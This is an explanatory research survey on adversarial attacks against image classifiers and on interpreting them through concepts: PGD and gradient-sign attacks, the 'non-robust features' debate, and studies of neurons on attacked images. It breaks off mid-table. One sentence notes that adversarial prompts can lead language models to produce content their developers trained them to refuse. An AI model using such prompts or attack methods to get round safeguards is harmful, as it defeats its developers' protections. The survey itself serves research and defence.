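# Interpreting adversarial attacks in terms of concepts: the state of research and the open problems

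## What an adversarial input is, and what explaining it by concepts means

An adversarial example is an input to a neural network that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, so that the network's answer changes although the correct answer does not. The familiar examples are photographs. An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class ("panda", "lemon", "tomato"), and outputs the class with the highest score. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the standard illustration of two pictures that look like the same panda to a person, only one of which the network classifies as a panda. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the small change to a picture that most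 increased the network's prediction error.

Making adversarial examples has since become routine, but explaining them has not. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that the field has lacked an account, based on a network's internal representations, of which perturbations succeed. Some researchers look for that account in concepts, which are properties of the input that a person can recognise and name, such as "round" or "striped". They want to know which concepts an attack switches on or off inside the network, and why such a small change to the pixels is enough to do it. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers; the work on language models is newer.

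### The attack and its limits

Write $x$ for the original input and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to it. A number $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$, so the altered input $x' = x + \delta$ has to stay inside a ball around the original:

$$\mathbb{B}_p(x,\varepsilon) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the size of the change. For $p = \infty$, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. For $p = 2$, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so an attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. An untargeted attack succeeds when the network $f$ gives any other answer, $f(x') \neq f(x)$. A targeted attack succeeds only when the network gives the answer the attacker chose, $f(x') = y_{\text{target}}$.

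These formulas don't include the correct label. Instead, they limit the change to a small ball around the original input, on the assumption that nobody would relabel a picture after so small a change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, chose their set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity between images, and left better notions of similarity to future research. The change can be visible. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. This allows each pixel to change by a quarter of its full range, and people can still read the digits without difficulty.

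The standard method for finding $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It works on the network's loss $L$, the number that training tries to make small and that is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a poor score. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. One step of PGD moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, and then pulls the result back inside the ball:

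$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathbb{B}_\infty(x,\varepsilon)}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right).$$

The operator $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has drifted more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Stevinson and colleagues, for instance, take 50 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ and restart five times. A targeted attack instead takes steps that decrease the loss for the label the attacker wants.

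PGD's reputation rests largely on an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five images, and the losses it reached were close together, with no outliers. They inferred that other attacks that use only gradients would not do much better, but granted that some isolated, far more damaging input might exist.

Some attacks don't limit the size of the change but restrict something else. An adversarial patch is a visible region of an image, like a sticker, where the attacker can set the pixels freely while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. An adversarial prompt is text that an attacker has worded, or padded with odd strings of characters, to make a language model produce something its developers trained it to refuse.

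An attack made for one network often works on another, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation computed on one network could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. Transfer can help an attacker fool a network they cannot inspect. It also limits how attacks can be explained, because a quirk of one network's weights cannot explain why a different network fails on the same picture.

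The best-known defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. Three years earlier Goodfellow and colleagues, with a cheaper one-step attack, had cut a digit classifier's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They noticed a side effect that bears on concepts: the weights of the adversarially trained network were more localised and easier to interpret.

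### Why small changes add up

It is natural to suspect that a network which fails on so small a change must be wildly irregular. Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that linear behaviour is enough. Take the simplest possible score, a weighted sum of the inputs, $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Adding $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. Each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and the sum grows most if the attacker picks $+\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and $-\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative. So the best perturbation is $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$, and it raises the score by

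$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The limit on each input stays the same however many inputs there are, while the sum gains a term with every new one.

Suppose every weight is $+1$ or $-1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The attack then shifts the score by 0.1 with 10 inputs, and by 100 with 10,000 inputs, the number in a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels. If the inputs are also $+1$ or $-1$, with no relation to the weights, most terms cancel and a typical score is about $\sqrt{n}$ in size, which is roughly 3 for 10 inputs and 100 for 10,000. The same one-percent change to each input therefore shifts the score by about a thirtieth of its typical size with 10 inputs, but by all of its typical size with 10,000. Random noise of equal size mostly cancels too, and shifts the score by only about 1 with 10,000 inputs, which is why ordinary noise in pictures seldom causes trouble.

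A large number of pixels helps the attacker when the positive and negative terms in a natural input's score mostly cancel, leaving the classifier only a small surplus as evidence. If natural inputs lined up with the weights so well that their scores also grew in proportion to $n$, adding pixels would give the attacker no advantage.

Real classifiers behave as the arithmetic suggests. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of those attacked at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. They extended the attack to deep networks by replacing $w$ with the gradient of the loss. This gives the fast gradient sign method, which is in effect a single full-size PGD step. One such step with $\varepsilon = 0.007$ changed the class predicted by GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier of the time. That $\varepsilon$ corresponds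 to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record.

It is less clear how far the linear argument holds for deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described it as the generally accepted explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its premise. Many networks are made of linear pieces, so one can compute exactly where the line from a picture to its attacked version crosses from one piece to another. The picture and its attacked version turned out to lie on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does rule out the literal version, in which the network is a single linear function around each input. A looser version seems to survive, in which the slope can change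 from piece to piece but the small contributions still mostly pull the same way. The success of one-step attacks suggests that they often do.

Either way, the argument explains how an attack is possible but not what it means. For the classifier of 3s and 7s, the best perturbation is the sign of every weight. This one-line formula is complete, but nobody can put into words what the attack changes. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the perturbation as a picture and remarked that a human observer would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

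### Features, concepts and ways to read them

The vocabulary for putting it into words comes from the study of networks' internals. A network computes in layers, and each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, the activation. One can picture the activation as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for some property of the input, and the usual working assumption is that the activation $h$ is roughly a sum of such directions,

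$$h(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the direction for property $j$ and $a_j(x)$ is how strongly the input shows it. Projecting $h$ onto $v_j$ then gives an estimate of $a_j$. The estimate is clean only when the directions are at right angles, which is impossible for all of them if the layer stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

Researchers work with directions rather than single units because Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units were just as meaningful as the units themselves. The assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction does not hold everywhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites networks that spread a property over several interacting subspaces, and treats the assumption as a useful approximation for some settings.

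A concept is a feature that a person can recognise and name. The directions in which an attack moves may not be concepts in this sense. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) thinks it likely that networks learn some human concepts and some that no human uses, and he counts adversarial examples as evidence against the view that networks must learn human concepts. Barez and colleagues nearly reverse the meanings of "concept" and "feature". Their concepts need no human description, and their features are whatever in the network corresponds to a concept that humans can interpret.

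"Feature" causes worse confusion because the literature on attacks uses it in two senses. It can mean a pattern in the data, which exists whether or not any network has learned it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) call pixel values features in this sense in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. A "non-robust feature" is also a pattern in the data, one that predicts the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. "Feature" can also mean a direction inside a network, and this report uses the word that way when it stands alone. "The attack exploits a feature" may therefore be a claim about photographs of lemons or about one layer of one classifier, and evidence for the first claim is not necessarily evidence for the second.

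A linear probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict one concept from one layer's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method. High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information in a simple form, but not that the network uses it.

A concept activation vector comes from much the same procedure. Kim and colleagues collect examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, train a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of random pictures, and take the vector perpendicular to the boundary. They then measure how fast the score for "zebra" rises as the activation moves along that vector. Because even a random set of pictures yields a vector, they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and reject any concept whose effect is not consistent across runs.

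A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both inaccuracy and the use of many directions at once. It needs no labelled concepts; people name the directions afterwards by looking at the pictures that activate each one most. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found, among 24,576 directions, one that responds to Brazilian scenes, from Rio de Janeiro's skyline to the flag. Unlike probes and concept vectors, a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to label, but many of its directions remain unnamed.

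### Three grades of explanation

Suppose PGD has altered a photograph of a lemon so that a classifier labels it a tomato. An explanation by concepts might be that the attack replaced the lemon's oval shape with a round one in the network's internal representation. There are three grades of evidence for such a claim: description, prediction and intervention.

Description means reporting which concepts changed. One can train probes for "oval" and "sphere", apply them to the activations of the original and the attacked picture, and compare the readings. *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing* (Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues, 2024) does this with the same pair of fruits. But a higher "sphere" reading has more than one possible explanation. The network may have answered "tomato" because it detected something round. Or the attack may have pushed the activation straight towards "tomato",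 and the "sphere" reading rose too because round things in the probe's training photographs were often tomatoes.

For this reason, Barez and colleagues class the evidence from probes and concept activation vectors as correlational. Stevens and colleagues object to concept activation vectors on the same ground. This is a little harsh on concept activation vectors, since the method measures how a small change along the vector would affect the score. But it cannot establish that the vector represents only the concept.

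Prediction is harder to get right by accident. Before running any attack, a researcher would work out from the network's internals that it will misclassify a lemon as a tomato at a smaller $\varepsilon$ than as a cucumber, or which way PGD will push each pixel. Stevinson and colleagues have done this for small artificial networks. The perturbations they calculated in advance had a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with the ones PGD found, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

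But good prediction doesn't require concepts. For the classifier of 3s and 7s, one can calculate the best attack exactly from the weights without knowing what it means. A successful forecast for the lemon supports the explanation only if the forecast depended on the "oval" and "sphere" directions, so that a different arrangement of the two would have changed it.

Intervention means changing the named concept directly while leaving the rest alone. One test takes the activation of the attacked lemon image, resets "oval" and "sphere" to their values for the original photograph, and lets the network finish its computation. If the answer returns to "lemon", the error depended on the attack's changes to these concepts. A second test makes those changes to the activation of the original photograph without altering a pixel. If the answer becomes "tomato", the changes were enough to cause the error.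 A control with an equally large push along an unrelated direction is also needed, because any push of that size might change the answer from "lemon". Freiesleben similarly defines representation so that a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering it changes the role the concept plays in the prediction.

Stevens and colleagues carry out such an intervention with a sparse autoencoder. They encode the activation and record the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. They then change the value of one feature, decode, add the missing part back, and compare the network's output before and after. On bird photographs, changing the features for particular markings changed the predicted species as they expected.

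Some studies also intervene on attacks, but not on named concepts. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that moving an activation along the main linear components of a perturbation reproduces the attack, but an algorithm picked out those components, and a person may not be able to name them. A negative result can also mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction which controls some behaviour may be only one of several ways in which the network represents the concept behind it. Resetting "sphere" might then fail to bring back "lemon" even though roundness did cause the error, because the network also encoded roundness somewhere the researchers had not checked.

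## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The linear argument explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a wrong answer, but not why training gives weight to directions that mean nothing to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the network weights these directions because they capture non-robust features, faint patterns that predict the label well enough to help classify new photographs. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour ears and a tail over any other pattern that predicts "cat" equally well. On this account, an attack changes the faint patterns so that they predict a different label, and leaves the ears and tail as they were.

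This proposal complicates efforts to explain attacks in terms of concepts. If it is right, the perturbation changes real evidence in the image, so the network's answer is in a sense reasonable, but there may be no word for what changed.

### Useful patterns and robust ones

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for a pattern in the data, which they define as any function $f$ that takes a picture and returns a number. One such function could measure how furry the picture looks. They rescale every $f$ so that it averages zero over the dataset and has a variance of one. Take two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Then $f$ is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

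$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho,$$

which means that $f$ tends to have the same sign as the label. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations that the attacker may add to $x$, and the infimum gives the worst case over that set for each picture. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

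Suppose furriness has an average $y \cdot f(x)$ of 0.6, and the attacker can lower it by only 0.1. Furriness is then 0.5-robustly useful. Suppose also that a faint texture averages 0.3, but the attacker can lower it by 1.0. A network that adds the two gets an average of 0.9 on clean pictures. If one perturbation can do both kinds of damage, the texture outweighs the furriness, and the average under attack is $0.5 - 0.7 = -0.2$. Ordinary training still includes the texture because it raises the score on clean pictures, whereas adversarial training counts the damage and so favors dropping it.

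In a 2019 discussion organised by the online journal *Distill*, two replies criticised these definitions as too loose. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) points out that the sum of a robust pattern that predicts the label and a fragile one that predicts nothing counts as useful and non-robust, although neither part is both. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) calls the definition vacuous, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the real data. Ilyas and colleagues grant that their formal definitions do not quite capture the intuitive idea, but answer that Goh's mixtures could not have produced their experimental results. Their argument therefore depends on the experiments.

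### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

The main experiment tests whether the changes an attack makes contain information about clean pictures. It has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original photographs. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, from a family of image networks that was standard at the time.
2. Give every training photograph a target class. In the random version, draw the target by lot. In the fixed version, take the next class on the list, so that every bird gets the target "cat" and every deer gets "dog".
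3. Run targeted PGD against the classifier, with a limit small enough that the attacked photograph looks nearly identical to the original.
4. Label each attacked photograph with its target, train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with clear pictures of birds labelled "cat". Ilyas and colleagues built it from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and from nine broad groups of animals in ImageNet, a much larger collection. The new networks reached the following accuracies on clean test photographs.

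| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed version has the lowest accuracies but is the stronger evidence. A network that relied on visible content would learn from it to label bird-shaped things "cat". It would then confidently label clean photographs of birds "cat" and score close to zero on the correct labels. The actual network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the test photographs and the shifted label for only 16.2%. It must have learned "cat" largely from whatever the attack had added to the birds, and those additions turned out to be good evidence for real cats. If the attack had exploited accidents of one network's training, the new network would have learned nothing useful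 from them.

The random version does not fully prevent a network from learning from visible content. With random targets, that content starts out unrelated to the new labels, but the attack may push it very slightly towards the target, for instance by making a dog look a trace more like a cat. A network can learn from even a weak tendency if it is consistent. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on only ten patterns that Goh could prove robust. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. Goh compares this with 88%, but that is the ImageNet figure. The leak looks larger against the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3%, and the measurement is a lower bound.

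On the fixed version the same method scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The visible content in that version is initially tied to the wrong class, and a small perturbation can't reverse this. A control by Ilyas and colleagues agrees closely with Goh. They remade both datasets using attacks on an adversarially trained network, which should make little use of fragile patterns. Networks trained on the remade datasets scored 25.2% for random targets and 5.8% for fixed ones. In the fixed case, the network had learned the visible content and scored 65.5% on the shifted labels.

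*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that an attack isn't necessary. A network trained on unaltered photographs, all of them mislabelled, still did well on the original test set. Wallace regards the relabelling experiment as one case of learning from errors. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives a plausible explanation. A moderately accurate network may associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse on grass a frog. A second network trained on such mistakes learns to associate green with "frog", which is often correct.

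I see no conflict with the original claim, because the second network can benefit only if the first learned something that holds for clean images.

But the green background is a pattern anyone can name, so a network can benefit from such training without learning anything people cannot see.

The theory also explains transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target dataset, which they made by attacking a ResNet-50. The better a design did on clean photographs after this training, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary network of the same design. Transfer alone would be weaker evidence, because networks that learn from the same data could also simply share a mistake.

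### Attacks that carry no useful pattern

Nakkiran showed that an attack can succeed without containing anything a new network could learn from. He attacked one network $f$ while holding ten others to the correct answer. The ten had the same design and the same training data, but different random starting weights. His attack looks for the $x'$ within the limit that minimises

$$L(f, x', y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

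The first term pulls $f$ towards the target, and the second penalises any change that would also mislead the other networks. With each pixel limited to a change of 8/255, the attack fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time, against 99.6% for ordinary PGD. But Nakkiran's attack transferred to a newly trained network outside the ten only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations. The new network scored 2.5% on the correct labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned to call birds "cat", as a person learning from the same pictures would.

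A network can be vulnerable even when the data seem to contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran made a dataset of all-black and all-white squares, added slight noise to the pixels, and gave 10% of the squares the wrong label. Pixel values ran from $-1$ to $+1$, and a simple linear rule can still tell black squares from white ones when each pixel changes by up to 0.9. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, could be fooled by changes of 0.01. When he stopped the training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

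Engstrom and colleagues, who wrote the original paper, replied that they meant that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, not all, so removing the defects from networks would not end the problem. They also note that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other networks and that networks do not learn useful patterns from them, which fits the relation they had found between transfer and learning.

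Their reply also claims, with less support, that networks trained on the fixed-target dataset learn the fragile patterns better than the visible content, as the 43.7% against 16.2% suggests. Nakkiran's run with ordinary PGD and the 8/255 limit gave the opposite result, with 23.7% on the correct labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. When he limited the total change instead, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. The network learned something from the fragile patterns in every case, but whether it learned them better than the visible content depended on the attack.

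On balance, the evidence suggests that PGD usually finds useful patterns. Ordinary PGD produced perturbations that transferred to other networks and that networks could learn from in training, and Nakkiran had to add a second term and ten more networks to get perturbations without useful patterns. But his result means that an attack's success doesn't show that it used a real pattern. More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that networks can learn from the perturbations because they encode interfering combinations of useful circuits.

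### Taking the fragile patterns out

If fragile patterns make networks vulnerable, then removing them from the training pictures should produce a more robust network without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues could not remove them directly, so they let an adversarially trained network decide what to keep. Write $g(x)$ for the activation of its last layer before the class scores. For each training photograph $x$ they started from another photograph, chosen at random, and changed its pixels until its activation nearly matched:

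$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

The result $x_r$ takes the label of $x$. What remains of the random starting photograph is unrelated to that label, so a new network can learn only from what the adversarially trained one responds to. A second dataset, built in the same way from an ordinary network, serves as a control. The table gives the accuracies on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 test photographs, with $\varepsilon$ limiting the total change ($p = 2$).

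| Training | Clean | $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, "robustified" photographs | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control photographs | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no single ingredient of ordinary training can be to blame for vulnerability on every dataset, since the same ingredients produced a fairly robust network here. That seems right, but the new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one used to make the pictures. Part of the gap arises because the new network was trained on robustified pictures but tested on ordinary ones. When Ilyas and colleagues tested one such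 network on robustified photographs instead, its accuracy under the weaker attack rose from 48.27% to 62.49%.

The control photographs mostly look like the random photographs they were made from, so their labels seem wrong. Yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of clean photographs correctly.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, retested the robustified pictures with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. Accuracy was about 19% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, not far below the original 21.85%. It was 12.37% when they instead limited the change to each pixel to 4/255. This kind of robustness evidently depends on the attack the source network was trained against. It also depended on the training method, and accuracy on robustified pictures was 0.23% with one method that uses no labels.

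### Whether other ways of training find the same patterns

Li and colleagues' more serious challenge is about whether the fragile patterns are useful. Ilyas and colleagues had tested this only with networks that learn from labels. Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful pattern should also help under other kinds of training, as edges and colours do. They compared ordinary training with three methods that need no labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar activations to altered copies of one picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear probe to predict the class.

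Because the methods differ in accuracy on normal photographs, Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the originals. They then took the lowest ratio across the four methods, which on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust patterns and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They call the non-robust patterns shortcuts specific to one way of training, much like a meaningless mark planted in the training pictures of one class.

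The failure occurs in both directions. Li and colleagues also made a dataset of fragile patterns by attacking a network trained by contrastive learning. Another contrastive network trained on this dataset reached 60.02% accuracy, while a network trained on it with labels reached 18.71%. Similarly, attacks transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when both networks were ResNet-50s.

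How much this weakens the original account depends on what "real" means. The relabelling experiment showed that the patterns predict the labels of unaltered photographs, and the later results do not contradict this. The patterns also have some use for the other methods. For contrastive learning the ratio was 0.433. If the original photographs gave about 79% accuracy, as in another of the paper's experiments, that ratio implies roughly 34%, well above guessing.

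Faintness is another reason to expect low scores, even from a genuine pattern. A network trained to fill in missing patches is barely penalised for ignoring a change too small to see. Contrastive learning crops and recolours its pictures heavily, which may wipe out a faint signal before the network can use it. The results may therefore reflect these training methods as much as the patterns. They do undermine the idea that the data alone determine which patterns a network will rely on. Engstrom and colleagues had already disclaimed that idea in 2019, writing that some useful patterns might be learnable only by certain network designs.

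### What people can recognise

A fragile pattern can still have a name. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against the sky, so the gradient may well tint the dog's picture blue. The tint could be too weak for anyone to notice, but "bluer" would still describe it. Other patterns have a technical description but no everyday one. In another reply to the 2019 paper, Hendrycks and Gilmer showed that networks could learn to classify photographs from only their high-frequency part, the rapid changes from pixel to pixel. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may miss such patterns because their eyesight is not sharp enough, or because they cannot take in something spread over the whole image.

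Robustness seems to go with readability. Ilyas and colleagues repeated their construction of the robustified pictures, starting from random noise instead of a photograph. Matching the activations of the adversarially trained network turned the noise into pictures that resembled the originals, but matching those of an ordinary network did not. Li and colleagues found the same on a larger dataset, where the pictures from the ordinary network looked like noise. An ordinary network's activations evidently constrain the visible content of a picture much less than an adversarially trained network's do.

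Gradients show the difference too. The gradient of an ordinary network's class score tends to look like noise when displayed as an image. Tsipras and others observed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful, and Ilyas and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of why.

In the model, the two classes have Gaussian distributions with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The best classifier for clean points takes the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so its gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The visible difference between the classes is $\mu$, but multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the gradient away from $\mu$ and towards directions in which the points hardly vary.

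In a two-dimensional example, let $\mu = (1, 0.1)$, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The two coordinates separate the classes equally well, because the centre lies one standard deviation from zero in each. But an attacker can cancel the second coordinate's contribution, on average, with a shift of only 0.1, while the first takes a shift of 1. The second coordinate is therefore a useful, non-robust feature. The gradient, $(1, 10)$, points almost entirely along this coordinate, and its cosine similarity with $\mu$ is only 0.20.

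Adversarial training in this model learns the correct $\mu$ but replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ depends on the attacker's limit. The added terms matter most where the variance was small. For $\lambda = 10$ the two variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, the gradient becomes roughly $(0.84, 0.73)$, and its similarity with $\mu$ rises to 0.82. The network has become less sensitive to a coordinate that was as informative as the other, and its gradient now looks more like the difference between the classes.

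The model is far simpler than a photograph classifier, and closeness to $\mu$ is a crude stand-in for what people can read. It can still explain why accuracy on clean pictures fell from 95.25% to 90.83% in the CIFAR-10 experiment, since a network that stops using some predictive patterns loses useful information. The drop could also have other causes, because adversarial training restricts a network in other ways.

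Adversarial training also changes the inside of the network. Gorton and Lewis cite separate 2019 work by Engstrom and others for the finding that adversarially trained networks have neurons that correspond to concepts people understand. Signs of the link appear even without adversarial training. Style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another by matching a network's activations, works with some ordinary networks but fails with ordinary ResNets. In his reply to the 2019 paper, Nakano found that it improves when the ResNet has had adversarial training.

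Engstrom and colleagues then measured how far an attack can move a layer's activation, relative to the typical distance between its activations for two different pictures. The early layers of AlexNet and VGG, two older designs, were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. Style transfer worked with these early layers but failed with the later, less robust ones. The comparison covers four networks, and Engstrom and colleagues present it as a hint that needs more work.

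Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on patterns people cannot recognise, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Methods that tidy an explanation until it looks sensible hide part of what the network uses. Some useful patterns may therefore never have a name. Philosophers have been more hopeful than engineers. Freiesleben reports that Buckner and Boge have each suggested that some of these patterns may stand for real scientific concepts people have not formed yet.

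Adversarial training can avoid the difficulty, but it produces a different network. The concepts a researcher finds in that network may do little to explain why the ordinary network, which still uses the fragile patterns, classified the lemon as a tomato.

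## How an attack changes the concepts read inside a network

An ordinary image network may rely on patterns that nobody can name, but people can name much of what its layers respond to. Researchers can therefore track how those responses change when an attack succeeds. They record a layer's activation for the original picture and for the attacked one, convert each activation into a list of concept readings, and compare the lists.

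The studies differ mainly in how they identify concepts in activations. Some start with properties that people have chosen and labelled. Others use an algorithm to split the activations into recurring parts and then interpret those parts. Researchers often call the parts "concepts" even when nobody can name them, so "components" is a safer word.

### Neurons that respond to the wrong picture

Early work interpreted networks one neuron at a time, by collecting the photographs that activated a neuron most and looking for what they had in common. Dong, Su and colleagues used the same method with attacked photographs in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017).

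They wanted attacks that did not depend on the quirks of one network, so they attacked three at once (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) by minimising

$$\lambda \cdot d(x, x') + \sum_{i=1}^{3} L(f_i, x', y_{\text{target}}),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two pictures. From each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set they made ten attacked versions, aimed at the ten classes the networks considered least likely. For every neuron they then took the top 1% of each collection, which is 500 real photographs and 5,000 attacked ones.

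One late neuron in VGG-16 responded to bird heads in unaltered photographs. The attacked photographs that activated it most showed all kinds of objects, and the network misclassified most of them as birds. The neuron did not respond to attacked photographs of birds.

Dong and colleagues also checked this across whole networks. For each neuron, let $p$ be the share of each class among its top real photographs, $q$ the same for what its top attacked photographs really show, and $\tilde q$ for the classes the attack aimed at. They compared $p$ with the other two by a cosine similarity that gives credit for related classes,

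$$\frac{p^\top C q}{\sqrt{p^\top C p}\,\sqrt{q^\top C q}}, \qquad C_{ij} = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} d_{ij}^2\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ counts the steps between two classes in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. Two kinds of domestic cat are two steps apart and get a credit of 0.14. A Persian cat and a wolfhound are four steps apart and get almost none. The more a neuron specialised in one group of related classes, the less its attacked photographs resembled its real ones in content, and the more they resembled them in target class.

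The experiment by Dong and colleagues shows that, on an attacked picture, the late neurons respond in line with the network's wrong answer, so their activity reveals more about the error than about the picture. Their conclusion that such neurons never truly detect objects, only patches that go with a particular answer, seems too strong. An attack aimed at "bird" has to raise the bird score, and an obvious way to do that is to activate a neuron that feeds the score. That neuron may still detect bird heads fairly well in ordinary photographs. Part of the result also follows from the experiment's design, because an attack aimed at the least likely classes will almost always push a photograph of a bird away from "bird".

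Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) measured the loss in a short follow-up with the same title. They used pictures with detailed labels for colours, textures, parts and objects, and calculated the percentage of neurons that matched a labelled concept. They also tested networks after a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when a picture and its attacked version produce different activations.

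| Network | Objects, real | Objects, attacked | Textures, real | Textures, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
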